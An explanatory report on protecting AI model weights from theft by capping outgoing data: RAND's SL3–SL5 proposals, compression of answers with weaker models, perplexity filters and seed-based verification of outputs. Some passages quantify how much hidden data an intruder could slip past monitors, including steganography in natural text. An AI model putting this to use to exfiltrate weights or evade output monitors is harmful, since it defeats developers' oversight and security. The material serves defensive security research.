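
A physical cap like the one in Thiergart and colleagues' draft standard slows a theft even if nobody notices it, but the defender then has to rely on the model becoming obsolete. A thief using the full capacity of a line capped at 100 kilobits per second would need 463 days to take the 4-bit copy of the trillion-parameter model. If the developer replaced its model every year and deleted the old weights, the thief would have 79 percent of the copy when the developer deleted the original.

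The layers of a model work in sequence, so a thief who is missing a fifth of them cannot simply run the rest. A carefully chosen part can still be useful, as with NVIDIA's cut-down model, so the defender should calculate *T* for the smallest useful part. Replacing the model gives less protection if the thief can reach an archived copy of the old one, or if the new model is only a lightly retrained version, because some of the stolen data may still be usable.

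Obsolescence does little against a thief who wants the model for one harmful purpose, and there the defender has to rely on detection.

### Choosing a rate

Thiergart and colleagues would have each organisation set its cap according to the size of the model and the time scale it considers acceptable, and they give no figure. Solving the formula for the rate supplies one:

$$R = \frac{S}{T \times u}$$

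Suppose the defender wants a thief to succeed no more than 1 percent of the time. The required *T* then follows from the daily chance of detection. The table uses 0.15 TB, the cautious planning size for the trillion-parameter model:

| Daily chance of detection | Time needed | Cap if *u* = 1 | Cap if *u* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90 days | 154 kbit/s | 1.5 Mbit/s |
| 1% | 458 days | 30 kbit/s | 300 kbit/s |
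| 0.1% | 12.6 years | 3 kbit/s | 30 kbit/s |

The strictest cap, 3 kbit/s, would allow the entire site to send about 60 words of uncompressed text per second. The loosest would allow about 500 times as much. Most of that gap comes from differences in the chance of detection, which a defender can raise with better monitoring, and the rest comes from differences in the usable fraction.

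## RAND's proposal for limiting output from systems that hold weights

RAND gave example numbers for output limits in its May 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, which lists 167 recommended measures. The report's benchmarks for SL3, SL4 and SL5 each cap the amount of data that may leave the systems holding the weights. At SL3 the cap applies to researchers' experiments, at SL4 to every network connection, and at SL5 to everything that leaves an isolated site, including discs and paper.

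All three caps depend on RAND's assumption that terabytes of weights are hard to copy unnoticed.

### Access to the weights at SL3

In the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, Nevo said that hundreds of employees had access to the weights even at the AI companies that took security most seriously. He asked listeners to imagine a chief executive who has 50 employees with that access and is 98 percent sure that each one won't steal. The chance that all 50 are honest is 0.98 to the power of 50, or about 36 percent, so at least one of them is probably a thief.

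Companies need many of these people to work with the model, so RAND recommends limiting what their access allows. At SL3, nobody may read the weights directly, and every user has to go through one of three interfaces: a set of reviewed functions, an environment with limited output, or an isolated room.

The reviewed functions are programs that the security team has checked and certified as hard to abuse. For ordinary use, a function could accept text and return either tokens or logits, which are scores for every possible next token. For fine-tuning, RAND suggests two functions, open only to trusted researchers, that let them experiment without seeing the weights. One runs the model forward and returns the output of its final layer. The other accepts gradients for that layer and returns gradients for the inputs.

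This approach depends on the quality of the review. RAND warns that a function returning a single weight by its position in the file could be run repeatedly until the user has all of them. An engineer could also extract the weights through a function that accepts any loss formula and returns the result.

The amount of data a function returns also matters. RAND's SL3 benchmark limits how fast one set of credentials can query the model, and RAND estimates that extracting all the weights at 100 tokens per second would probably take months. A token from a vocabulary of 160,000 carries at most about 17 bits, so at that rate a thief who could fill every answer with stolen data would need almost 150 years to get 1 TB through one account. If the function returns 16-bit logits, each token comes with 2.56 million bits of data, and the same thief would need less than nine hours. A cap on tokens per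 second protects the weights only if the function returns nothing except tokens.

The isolated room is for people who need to read large parts of the weights, such as some interpretability researchers, who study how a model works internally. They can run any code and look at as much output as they like on a computer without network connections or working ports. Guards keep electronic devices from entering or leaving. RAND assumes that people can carry out little information in their heads or on paper. The room is expensive and hard to scale, and RAND expects that it may become harder to keep out hidden devices.

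RAND would allow 100 people to use the output-limited environment, 50 to use the isolated room and 20 to make full copies of the weights. Many existing debugging and interpretability tools fit none of the three interfaces because they give the user the complete weights.

### Running any code behind an output limit

The output-limited environment is the only one of the three interfaces that relies on the weights being large. A researcher uploads code and data to a secure server over an input-only connection. The server runs the code with full access to the weights and returns the results over a separate connection with capped output. The security team does not have to review the code, because even a program written to steal the weights can send out only as much as the cap allows.

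RAND suggests keeping total annual output below, for example, 1 percent of the size of the weights, and gives 400 KB per hour as a possible speed for the output connection. It doubts that 1 percent of a model's weights would be useful to a thief, but adds that this could change as the field develops.

Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that the cap has to count every kind of output, since a program could disguise the weights as something harmless. He thought researchers could still work under the cap because people can't take in more than about 100 bits per second. Charts are a problem because software usually sends them as images, so he suggested sending only the data and drawing the chart on the researcher's own computer. A plot of 1,000 points takes 8 KB if each coordinate is a 4-byte number, while an image of it might take 100 KB. At 400 KB per hour, a researcher could receive 50 such plots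 as data but only four as images.

Companies would have to build the software for this. RAND also wants it to keep researchers from using up their allowance by accident.

### Discounts for compression and partial theft

RAND advises against basing an output limit on the model's size in memory. Because 4-bit copies work well, a defender should assume that a thief needs to take only 4 bits per weight. Part of a mixture-of-experts model, such as 25 percent of its weights, may also be dangerous if stolen. Since researchers will probably find more ways to shrink models, RAND recommends treating the effective size as at most a tenth of the size in memory, and preferably less.

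For the trillion-parameter model, 2 TB of BF16 weights shrink to 0.5 TB at 4 bits, and a quarter of that is 0.125 TB. Together, the two named discounts make the model 16 times smaller, more than RAND's minimum of ten. In the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Nevo combined the 4-bit discount with taking one expert out of eight, which makes the model 32 times smaller, or 0.0625 TB.

Later tests on large models support RAND's size reduction for 4-bit weights well. The evidence that a thief could take only a quarter or an eighth of the experts and still have a useful model is much weaker. Nevo described the experts as independent models, but in current designs each layer has its own experts and sends each token to a different selection of them, so no eighth of the file works as a model by itself. NVIDIA kept 62 percent of its model's parameters and still needed distillation to repair it. Even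 so, RAND's overall size reduction was a good estimate for 2024. A cautious defender should now plan for 0.15 TB, which is about 13 times smaller than the BF16 weights.

Dividing a model's size in memory by a fixed factor gives different answers for different formats of the same model. Dividing by ten reduces the 2 TB file to 0.2 TB and the 4-bit file to 0.05 TB, although a thief could make the second file from the first. Starting from the 12 TB training checkpoint gives 1.2 TB, more than twice the size of an ordinary 4-bit copy. Counting bits per parameter is safer. The 0.15 TB planning size is 1.2 bits for each of the trillion parameters, however the developer stores them.

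### Checking the quotas

RAND's example figures for the output-limited environment are inconsistent. The limit of 400 KB per hour is about 111 bytes, or 889 bits, per second. RAND defends it by saying that researchers cannot read more than about 100 bits per second, but the limit is almost nine times that rate. In the interview, Nevo gave 100 bits per second as a possible cap on the output itself. Since 400 KB per hour is close to 100 *bytes* per second, someone may have confused bits with bytes, although RAND may also have wanted some room above reading speed.

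RAND also suggests a quota of 1 GB of output per month for each approved researcher and a hard limit on the number of accounts, for example 50. A connection capped at 400 KB per hour carries only about 290 MB in a month, which is less than one researcher's quota, so the quotas only make sense with a faster connection.

RAND argues that stealing a model through these quotas would take so long that the theft would be less feasible or useful, even if several researchers took part. For a 1 TB model, one researcher would need 1,000 months, or 83 years. Using all 50 accounts would take 20 months, or two months if the model's effective size is 100 GB. The 50 quotas add up to 600 GB a year, which is 60 percent of the 1 TB model and 60 times the suggested cap of 1 percent.

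The table compares these figures for a 1 TB model with an effective size of 100 GB, assuming a thief can use all of the permitted output. The row on reading speed assumes 50 people each read 100 bits per second for 160 hours a month.

| Rule for the whole team | Output per year | Share of the 1 TB model | Time to take 100 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 GB a month for each of 50 accounts | 600 GB | 60% | 2 months |
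| 1 percent of the size in memory per year | 10 GB | 1% | 10 years |
| As much as 50 people can read | 4.3 GB | 0.43% | 23 years |
| One connection at 400 KB per hour | 3.5 GB | 0.35% | 29 years |
| 1 percent of the effective size per year | 1 GB | 0.1% | 100 years |

The quota of 1 GB per researcher per month allows far more output than the other rules do. A defender can avoid this mistake by choosing the total first and then dividing it among the accounts. If 50 researchers share a yearly limit of 1 percent of 1 TB, each gets about 17 MB a month. If the defender first applies the tenfold discount, as RAND's advice on effective size implies, each gets about 1.7 MB a month. The whole team then gets 1 GB a year, which is what RAND's quota would give one researcher each month.

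Someone who reads 100 bits per second for 160 hours a month takes in 7.2 MB, so a monthly quota of 10 MB would cover everything a researcher could read. Fifty such quotas total 6 GB a year, which is under the 1 percent cap. Files meant for other programs, such as recordings of a model's internal activity, would exceed the quota, so researchers would have to analyse them on the secure server or in the isolated room.

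Personal quotas work best against a single dishonest employee, who would need more than eight years to take 100 GB at 1 GB a month, but they work badly against an intruder who takes over many accounts or the software that counts the output. Total output therefore needs its own cap, enforced outside the server. RAND's limit on the number of accounts helps, but its access rule would admit 100 people. At 1 GB each per month, they could take out 1.2 TB a year, which is more than the entire model.

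RAND warns that rate limiting may stop being workable if much smaller models become dangerous. NVIDIA's cut-down model, for example, is 22.1 GB, so fifty accounts with 1 GB quotas could copy it out in about two weeks. Capping output at 1 percent of the model's size per year would limit the whole team to 56 bits per second, roughly half the speed at which one person reads.

### Hardware limits at SL4

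At SL4, RAND extends the limit from researchers' experiments to all continuous communication out of a "protected setup", which can be a single machine or a whole data center. Even the company's own offices count as outside the setup. Hardware has to enforce the limit, for example through low-bandwidth cables. RAND suggests limiting total output to 5 percent of the size of the weights per year, but says more research is needed to choose the threshold accurately.

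For the 2 TB of BF16 weights, a limit of 5 percent a year is 100 GB, or about 25 kilobits per second. Ordinary network cables are much too fast. Even the oldest common version of Ethernet, at 10 megabits per second, could carry almost 20 copies of the weights in a year. A 19.2-kilobit-per-second serial link, of the kind that once connected modems, would stay within the limit.

RAND also wants each outside connection to go through a simple, specialised chip that accepts inference requests and cannot run arbitrary code. To check that nothing gets around the limit, the company would run software inside the protected setup that constantly tries to copy itself to the internet, and a team of testers would look for other ways out. RAND suspects that standard cloud services could not meet these requirements.

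The 5 percent limit applies to each protected setup, and a company may have several, each with its own copy of the weights. An intruder who controlled 20 setups could take a full 2 TB copy in a year, or could do so with only two given the tenfold discount. A company with many setups therefore has to set one limit on their combined output.

This matters most for public services. At 25 kilobits per second, a site can send roughly 500 words of uncompressed text per second. Altman's figure of 100 billion words a day for OpenAI in early 2024 is about 1.2 million words per second, so OpenAI would have needed some 2,200 protected setups. Even if each met the 5 percent limit, together they could have let out 110 copies of the weights a year. RAND's example is therefore usable for a site that does research or training, or serves a few customers, but not for a mass-market chatbot.

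### Isolation at SL5

At SL5, RAND expects the developer to train the model, and do any research that needs direct access to the weights, on a network with no connection to the outside world. Data can leave only on encrypted physical media that hold at most a hundredth of the weights, and only after several people review and approve it. RAND says these transfers should be rare and caps the total across all forms of communication at 50 GB a month.

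The example caps get looser as the security level rises, at least for a 1 TB model:

| Level | What the cap covers | RAND's example | Output per year | Time to take 100 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL3 | The environment for researchers' own code | 1% of the weights per year | 10 GB | 10 years |
| SL4 | All continuous connections of one protected setup | 5% of the weights per year | 50 GB | 2 years |
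| SL5 | Everything that leaves the isolated network | 50 GB per month | 600 GB | 2 months |

Part of the reason is that the higher caps have to cover more kinds of output, and that the SL5 network is isolated, so an intruder cannot get data out unless someone carries it. The 50 GB cap alone would still do little to stop a thief who tricked the reviewers into approving a removal. As text, 50 GB is about 8 billion words a month, far too many for anyone to read. If removals really are rare, a much lower cap would cause little disruption. One gigabyte a year would still allow more than 160 million words.

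The SL5 cap is a fixed number of gigabytes, so it protects small models less than large ones. One month's allowance would be enough to copy out NVIDIA's 22.1 GB model twice. Thiergart and colleagues avoid this problem by tying their cap to the model's size.

An isolated network cannot serve customers, so RAND proposes a separate arrangement for production. Banks and certificate authorities keep cryptographic keys in hardware security modules, devices that use a key without releasing it. RAND proposes similar devices that would hold a model's weights, run inference and limited fine-tuning, and have no function that outputs the weights. These devices could then send out large volumes of answers, because the weights would never reach the network.

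RAND considers this far more robust than its other approaches but knew of no device of this kind in 2024. Engineers would also have to work out how many such devices could share a large model, and how to keep a thief from reconstructing the weights from gradients and answers.

### The disagreement among RAND's experts

RAND reports a "heated debate" over rate limits, part of a wider disagreement among its experts. They largely agreed on the measures for SL1 and SL2. For SL4 and SL5, some thought the SL3 measures would already stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. The most controversial measures at these levels were those expected to hurt productivity, collaboration and company culture.

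RAND interviewed 32 people, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies, who would have to work under such limits. It does not say which side these staff took on rate limits. It also summarises the two positions without giving the arguments behind them, but its own recommendations and Nevo's comments supply some of them.

A rate limit can serve as one of the independent layers of security that RAND wants, each able to protect the weights after all the others have failed. RAND wants two such layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. The limit can also give researchers more freedom than the reviewed functions do. Some employees complained to Nevo's team about having to use only code approved in advance, and he presented the output-limited environment as an alternative that lets them run their own code.

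However, a limit loose enough to be convenient may protect very little, as with the 1 GB quotas, while a strict one requires rebuilding tools that people use every day.

The two sides may have been thinking partly of different systems. RAND describes the dispute as one about "systems with access to the weights", which covers both a research server with 50 users and a chatbot with 100 million. A strict cap is much easier to justify for the research server. A company could test this by giving one research group 10 MB quotas for a few weeks and recording which tasks the limit blocked.

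RAND's experts overwhelmingly supported confidential computing, in which a protected part of the chip decrypts the weights and runs only approved code. It does not replace a rate limit, because without one, a thief who finds a flaw in the protected hardware could copy the weights out at the full speed of the network.

In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a later policy essay, Nevo still recommends rate limits on employees' access to weights, alongside reviewed interfaces and isolated networks. The agenda for a data center security workshop, published by the US standards agency NIST (2026), lists a RAND talk on an SL3 standard. Such a standard would probably need firmer numbers than the examples RAND offered as a rough benchmark in its 2024 report.

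### Secure inference data centers

In 2024, RAND wrote that SL5 was not yet achievable. In his essay, Nevo suggested working toward it by first building small government-backed pilot sites that run trained models but do not pretrain new ones. Such a site could also take in a model found to be dangerous only after training. He estimated that full-scale SL5 facilities would need tens of billions of dollars.

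RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes dividing data centers that run trained models into strictly separated partitions connected by data diodes, which are links that carry data in only one direction. A typical data diode is an optical fibre with a light source at one end and a light sensor at the other, so the receiving side cannot send anything back.

One-way links like these let a defender bring questions and updates into the partition that holds the weights without opening a way out. The system still has to send answers out, so at least one link must point outward. A one-way link doesn't limit how much data flows in its permitted direction, so the exfiltration time calculation still applies to the outward link. The defender does get a single, known exit to cap and monitor.

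The rules for messages between partitions could also be a weak point. RAND wants engineers to verify them formally, which means proving mathematically that the design behaves as specified for every possible input. Because such proofs are practical only for simple components, the design includes as few features as possible, each built for a single purpose.

Comer, who works at RAND, and Young made similar choices in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (2026), where they planned a data center to withstand a state attacker. They started from the losses they wanted to prevent, then removed every step and feature the facility could do without. Their design has custom equipment, fixed software, no networking, tight control over what people bring in, and very few staff on site. It tolerates delays and runs intermittently. They concluded that adding security controls to a general-purpose data center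 has "limited upside".

RAND lists limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access as operational drawbacks of its design. Limited connectivity rules out many uses in which a model searches the web or works with other online services. Fixed software makes it slow to introduce a faster inference program or a new model architecture, and restricted access slows repairs. RAND accepts that the design is therefore unsuitable for general use. It recommends such data centers for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and says companies or governments could build them now with proven technology.

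## How much data a model service has to send out

A research team can work within a quota of a few megabytes a month, but a company that sells a model's answers has to send each one to a customer. If the company sets its egress limit below demand, customers wait or go elsewhere. To lower the limit, it has to serve the same customers with less data.

Altman put OpenAI's output at 100 billion words a day in early 2024, which is roughly 130 billion tokens. Each token takes 17 bits, or about 2 bytes, to send uncompressed, so the output would have been about 270 GB a day. Two days of output would have matched the 0.5 TB of the trillion-parameter model's 4-bit weights.

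### Why a top model might send out fairly little

Ryan Greenblatt argued in a 2024 Redwood Research essay that a developer might cap total uploads so tightly that an intruder who controlled every server still could not get the weights out. If customers made a company's best model process vastly more tokens than it was trained on, he reasoned, the company would do better to put more computing power into training a better model. He therefore expects such a model to process at most 10 to 100 times as many tokens in use as in training, and possibly far fewer.

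The Chinchilla scaling laws, published by Google's DeepMind in 2022, imply that a developer gets the most capable model for its computing budget by training on about 20 tokens per parameter. The trillion-parameter model would process 20 trillion tokens in training and, by Greenblatt's estimate, up to 2,000 trillion in use.

Most of those tokens are customers' prompts, which the service doesn't need to send out. If a tenth of the tokens are answers, the model sends out at most 200 trillion tokens in its lifetime, or 400 TB at 2 bytes each. That is 200 times the size of the BF16 weights, which fits Greenblatt's expectation that the total will stay within a few orders of magnitude of the model's size.

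Other data can also stay inside the data center. A reasoning model writes a long chain of intermediate steps before its answer, but customers usually need only the answer. Some services generate several answers and need to send only the best one. The developer's researchers could work in a neighbouring data center with its own upload limit, because much of their data never needs to travel further.

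The economic argument applies only to a company's best model. Developers train cheaper models on many more tokens per parameter, to make them as good as possible at a small size, and use them for most of the traffic. Greenblatt gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo as a likely example and expected upload limits to protect such models less well or at a higher cost.

### Sending only what a weaker model cannot guess

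The largest saving in Greenblatt's plan comes from compressing the answers. The strong model runs in an inner data center. An outer data center deals with customers, and both hold a copy of a weaker model that the developer could afford to lose. The weaker model reads the answer so far and gives a probability for every possible next token. A method called arithmetic coding then spends few bits on tokens the weaker model expected and more on surprising ones:

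$$\text{bits} = \sum_i -\log_2 q(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

Here *q* is the probability that the weaker model gave to the token *x* that the strong model chose. A token with a probability of 1/16 takes 4 bits, one with 1/2 takes 1 bit, and one with 0.93 takes about 0.1 bits. The outer data center runs the same weaker model on the same text, so it can recover the exact answer from the bits.

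Greenblatt thought an average of 0.1 bits per token was plausible, though he called himself "radically uncertain". To reach that rate, he would train the weaker model to imitate the strong one and train the strong one toward short answers that the weaker model predicts well.

At 0.1 bits per token, a message's addressing information can take more space than its content. Customers want to see answers appear as the model writes them, so the inner data center has to send many small messages. Greenblatt suggested bundling 128 conversations and sending about 10 tokens from each at a time, or roughly 100 bits of content. The addressing information on a standard internet packet takes at least 320 bits, so he would replace the standard protocol with one that labels each bundle in 8 or 16 bits.

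Fabien Roger tested the compression for the essay with Pythia models, which are open and come in many sizes. He fine-tuned a large model on answers to instructions, trained a smaller one to imitate it, and measured how well the smaller one predicted new answers from the large model. Its predictions were accurate enough to compress the answers to less than 1 bit per token. For a fixed gap between the two models, this number kept falling as both grew, but Greenblatt doubted that it would go below 0.1 bits without further measures. The test used the kind of text that is easiest to compress, since the large model always chose its highest-scoring token, whereas services often add some randomness.

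### A book for every person

To show how far such a scheme could go, Greenblatt imagined GPT-6, then two generations away, writing a 100,000-token book for every person on Earth. He assumed that GPT-4 compresses to 1 TB and that each generation has ten times as many parameters, so GPT-6 would take up 100 TB, or 10¹⁴ bytes. Eight billion books come to 8 × 10¹⁴ tokens. At 0.1 bits per token, they would take up about 10¹³ bytes, a tenth of the size of the weights.

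The result depends equally on compression and model size. At 1 bit per token, close to what Roger measured, the books take as much space as the weights, and at 2 bytes per token they take 16 times as much. At 0.1 bits per token, the same books would take 20 times as much space as the 4-bit weights of a trillion-parameter model.

Greenblatt later checked the number of books against Altman's figure for OpenAI's output. If GPT-4 wrote a tenth of OpenAI's words, it produced about 2 trillion tokens in six months. With tenfold growth per generation, GPT-6 would produce about 2 × 10¹⁴, a quarter of the tokens in the books.

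He estimated about a 25 percent chance that upload limits could relatively cheaply force attackers to break into the building to get the weights. He gave about a 60 percent chance that serious effort on compression and upload limits would be a useful line of defence, even without strong guarantees. He based these odds on 30 to 50 hours of thought, said he was not a security expert, and had no review from specialists. The odds assume that the defender can count uploads reliably. He proposed splitting the signal in the outgoing fibre to feed several monitors built from different hardware, and using cables too slow to carry the weights quickly even if every monitor failed.

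### Token volumes reported in 2025

The LessWrong post *text compression can help secure model weights* cites a token total for OpenRouter, a company that passes requests on to many models, and a commenter on the post added totals for OpenAI's API and Google. The commenter estimated from OpenRouter's data that about a tenth of all tokens are answers, and the table applies that share to all three services. The table's last column uses 1.4 bits per token, the figure *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* reports for real chatbot conversations.

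| Service | Tokens processed | Answer tokens per day | Size at 2 bytes per token | Size at 1.4 bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter, November 2025 | 7 trillion a week | 0.1 trillion | 0.2 TB a day | 0.02 TB a day |
| OpenAI's API, October 2025 | 8.64 trillion a day | 0.86 trillion | 1.7 TB a day | 0.15 TB a day |
| Google, July 2025 | about 1,000 trillion a month | 3.3 trillion | 6.7 TB a day | 0.6 TB a day |

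At this rate, OpenAI's API would produce about 1.6 × 10¹⁴ answer tokens in six months, not counting ChatGPT, which is close to what Greenblatt projected for GPT-6. The weights have not grown to match. The commenter cites Elon Musk's figures of 3 trillion parameters for xAI's Grok 4 and 6 trillion for its planned successor. At 4 bits each, 6 trillion parameters take 3 TB, about a thirtieth of the 100 TB in Greenblatt's calculation.

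Even after compression, OpenAI's API would send out 0.15 TB a day, which is also a cautious estimate of the size of a stolen trillion-parameter model. The strict version of the plan, in which all the output a model ever produces takes up less space than its weights, therefore fails for a model that large with that much traffic.

These totals cover every model a company offers, and outsiders don't know what share of the traffic goes to the largest one. If the largest model handled a tenth of OpenAI's API traffic, its compressed answers would total 15 GB a day, and an intruder who took over all of that traffic would need 10 days to send out 0.15 TB. The commenter also expected volumes to have grown about 16-fold between July 2025 and March 2026, by extending the doubling that Google reported between May and July. That is a guess from two data points, but growth of that size would cut the 10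 days to 15 hours.

### Reasoning models, agents and media

Reasoning models have changed both sides of the comparison between model size and the amount of text a service sends out. They use more computing power for each token the customer sees, so a company can spend heavily on running a model while sending out little text. But this spending also gives developers a reason to make models smaller, so that each hidden token costs less to generate, and smaller models are quicker to steal.

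Software agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, read far more than they write. *Text compression can help secure model weights* estimates usage from about 20 of the author's colleagues in AI safety, who use APIs and coding agents. Together they received about 5 GB a week and sent about 20 times as much. This supports the premise that prompts make up most of the traffic, but each person still received about 36 MB a day, over a thousand times the ten pages of text that Brown and colleagues assumed for an ordinary user. Companies could send out less by running an agent's tools next to the model, so that only the finished work has to be sent. If the tools run on the customer's computer, the service has to send out every command.

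The post uses the same team to show when size gives almost no protection. If the team runs a public model with a private adapter, a small set of extra weights that specialises the model, the adapter is perhaps only 10 to 200 MB. An attacker sending data at the team's normal rate of 0.7 GB a day could copy it out in 20 minutes to seven hours.

Images and audio weaken the argument most. The 1.5 MB image in Brown and colleagues' model takes more bits than 80 of Greenblatt's books at 1.4 bits per token. Karvonen (2024), in *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration*, suggested adding weak models that compress and decompress images and audio, but a tight limit would still be far easier to set for text.

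### A terabyte of text a day

The LessWrong post estimates that a thief could take the weights in about a day, assuming that OpenAI sends out about 1 TB of text a day. That daily figure contains two errors that nearly cancel. The author starts from OpenRouter's trillion tokens a day, counts them as 500 GB when they would take 2 TB at 2 bytes each, and assumes that half are answers, while conceding that this is probably too many. If the tokens take 2 TB and one tenth are answers, OpenRouter sends out 0.2 TB a day. OpenAI, which the author guesses is four times as large, would send out 0.8 TB.

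The author accepted the objection that somebody would notice a day-long outage and suggested scaling the result, so that an intruder who could take a tenth of the traffic would need ten days. For the 0.15 TB planning size, that intruder would need 36 hours.

The author still values the limit as a backstop because it is simple and may need fewer than 200 lines of code. To leave room for busy hours, he suggests a token bucket, a counter that fills at a steady rate up to a maximum and goes down as data leaves. (Here a token is permission to send some data, not a piece of text.) The service can send a burst when the bucket is full, but over a whole day it cannot send much more than the steady rate allows.

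Two lines of research aim to delay theft of the weights by more than a day. One limits how much stolen data an intruder can hide in the model's answers. The other shrinks the answers so that the company can lower its cap on outgoing data.

### Checking that answers came from the model

Karvonen proposed running a small language model over outgoing text and holding back anything to which the model assigns too low a probability. The filter could make many mistakes and still slow a theft. If it let 1 GB a day through unchecked, sending out 2 TB of weights would take 2,000 days, and at 100 MB a day it would take 20,000. At the planning size of 0.15 TB, the times would be 150 and 1,500 days. Rinberg and colleagues point out that a capable adversary could hide data in text that reads naturally, which such a filter would pass.

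Their own method, from November 2025, checks whether the claimed model would have produced each answer. Models usually choose tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, and the software derives every random choice from a starting number called a seed. The same model with the same prompt and seed should therefore choose the same tokens. Small rounding differences between machines sometimes change the result, and in the experiments they left more than one possible choice at about 2 percent of tokens.

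The service logs each prompt, answer and seed, and a separate, isolated verification server checks a random sample. The server processes each sampled answer in a single pass, which is typically 3 to 10 times as fast as generating text token by token, and calculates how likely the recorded seed was to produce each token.

An intruder who wants to avoid detection can use only the choices that the verifier would accept. If it would accept just one token at some position, that position can carry no hidden data. If it would accept two, the choice between them can carry 1 bit. The sum gives an upper limit for a whole answer, where *A* is the set of acceptable tokens at each position *t*:

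$$\text{hidden bits} \le \sum_t \log_2 |A_t|$$

If 2 percent of positions had two acceptable tokens and the rest had one, an answer could carry 0.02 bits per token, compared with 17 for an unchecked token. Rinberg and colleagues treat this as a simplification, because an intruder might find prompts that allow more choices.

For the largest model in the tests, the method gave about 0.1 percent of correctly generated tokens its most suspicious score, so Rinberg and colleagues added a second check. They class an unlikely token as merely suspicious if it is among the model's eight highest-ranked tokens, because a choice among eight can carry at most 3 bits. They class unlikely tokens of lower rank as dangerous.

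The tests covered four open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, using 500 prompts from real conversations and answers of up to 500 tokens. The bound of less than 0.5 percent of the traffic, or about 0.08 bits per token, is for the largest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B. On a service that sends out 1 TB a day, 0.5 percent is 5 GB. At that rate, a thief would need 30 days to send out the 0.15 TB copy.

The paper's abstract gives a false-positive rate below 10⁻² (1 percent) for this result, but its list of contributions gives 10⁻² percent, a hundred times lower. The difference matters if the service blocks every answer with a flagged token. If the rates apply to single tokens and errors are independent, the service would block 99 percent of honest 500-token answers at a rate of 1 percent, and about 5 percent at 0.01 percent. It could instead regenerate a flagged answer, or act only when one user or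 server collects many flags.

Checking a sample of messages takes little work. Rinberg and colleagues assume 2 KB per message, so 1 TB a day is 500 million messages. If an intruder altered 1 percent of them, checking one message in 5,000 would include about 1,000 altered ones.

The bound holds only if the verification server is not compromised, the intruder cannot change the logs or predict the sample, and no data leaks through other signals such as the timing of messages. An intruder skilled enough to take over the main servers may well try to take over the verification server too, but that server is easier to protect because it can be slower and almost completely disconnected from the rest.

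### Shrinking the answers

*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* is the most thorough test of Greenblatt's idea of compressing text with a weaker model. The researchers used Mistral 7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, to compress conversations between real users and chatbots. Arithmetic coding reduced the text to 18 percent of its uncompressed size. They then trained ten adapters, each on one kind of conversation, such as programming or role-play. The right adapter reduced the size to 9 percent, and software that picked an adapter from the prompt alone reached 10 percent, even though it chose the right one only 55 percent of the time. On a second collection of conversations, adapters reduced the size from 17 to 10 percent. Ordinary programs such as gzip reduced a sample of these conversations to between 36 and 49 percent.

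The best of these results, about 1.4 bits per token, is still 14 times the 0.1 that Greenblatt hoped for. But Mistral 7B was not trained to imitate a particular strong model, so a developer that trained one of its own models to imitate another could probably do better.

The size fell further when the researchers let the wording change. They had Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's largest model at the time of the tests, solve competition mathematics problems and then rewrite each solution as briefly as possible. After compression, the rewrites took up 3.9 percent of the original size, compared with 7.3 percent for the full solutions. Choosing the most compressible of ten rewrites lowered this to 3.4 percent. Selecting for compressibility changed accuracy by no more than a few percentage points, but the researchers did not test whether the short answers were clear or useful.

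Their most extreme method sends ten bits per answer. Claude Haiku 4.5, a much smaller model than Opus, attempts the problem outside the boundary and asks ten yes-or-no questions about its solution. Opus answers them from inside, and Haiku revises its solution. The inner data center can run a copy of Haiku to predict the questions, so only the answers have to cross. A typical Opus solution to a problem from AIME, an American mathematics competition, takes about 18,000 bits, and ten bits is about 0.06 percent of that.

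The paper's abstract says that this recovers 23 to 72 percent of the gap between the models on easier tests and 7 to 38 percent on harder ones. Much of the gain comes from Haiku checking its own work. In a control experiment, Haiku answered its own questions, so no information came from Opus at all. The table gives the share of problems Haiku had first got wrong, and a stronger model right, that it then solved:

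| Test | Problems | Haiku answers its own questions | Opus answers them |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 110 | 19.1% | 23.3% |
| MATH (geometry) | 51 | 28.1% | 37.3% |
| AIME | 34 | 10.8% | 6.9% |
| MBPP (short Python programs) | 44 | 36.4% | 37.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 206 | 6.5% | 7.9% |

Opus's ten bits added at most about 9 percentage points, even though the researchers gave Opus the correct answer to each problem while it replied. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so Opus could have sent it in ten bits.

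Because the method fails so often, the researchers propose using a rewrite or exact compression when it does. These fallbacks then account for nearly all the traffic. If ten bits were enough for 30 percent of answers and exact compression shrank the rest to 10 percent of their original size, the average would still be 7 percent.

Compression also takes computing power, since the small model has to run on both sides of the boundary. Mistral 7B does about a seventh as much calculation per token as Mistral Large 4, which has 52 billion active parameters, so running it twice would add roughly a quarter to the larger model's computation. A rewrite needs a second round of generation by the strong model.

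A harder problem is that both copies of the small model must calculate exactly the same probabilities, because a tiny rounding difference between two machines can garble the rest of an answer. The researchers restart the code at regular intervals so that an error spoils only one block. They also cite a method that sends extra bits to correct mismatches, but they describe the problem as open.

The table compares these methods for a service that would otherwise send out 1 TB of text a day, assuming the thief can use everything each method leaves available.

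| Method | Most a thief can take per day | Time for the 0.5 TB 4-bit copy | Time for the 0.15 TB copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No compression | 1 TB | 12 hours | 3.6 hours |
| Mistral 7B alone | 180 GB | 2.8 days | 20 hours |
| Mistral 7B with adapters | 100 GB | 5 days | 36 hours |
| Brief rewrites (tested on mathematics) | 39 GB | 13 days | 3.8 days |
| Greenblatt's 0.1 bits per token (not achieved) | 6 GB | 80 days | 24 days |
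| Verification, no compression | 5 GB | 100 days | 30 days |

Verification protects better than any demonstrated compression method, but its bound fails if an intruder takes over the verification server, whereas a cap on compressed traffic still holds. A company could use both, though the protections do not multiply. Verification limits the thief to about 0.08 bits per token of the answer, however compactly the service sends it, so compressing the text tenfold would not raise the time needed to steal the 0.15 TB copy from 30 days to 300.

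## Egress limits in practice and what they do not stop

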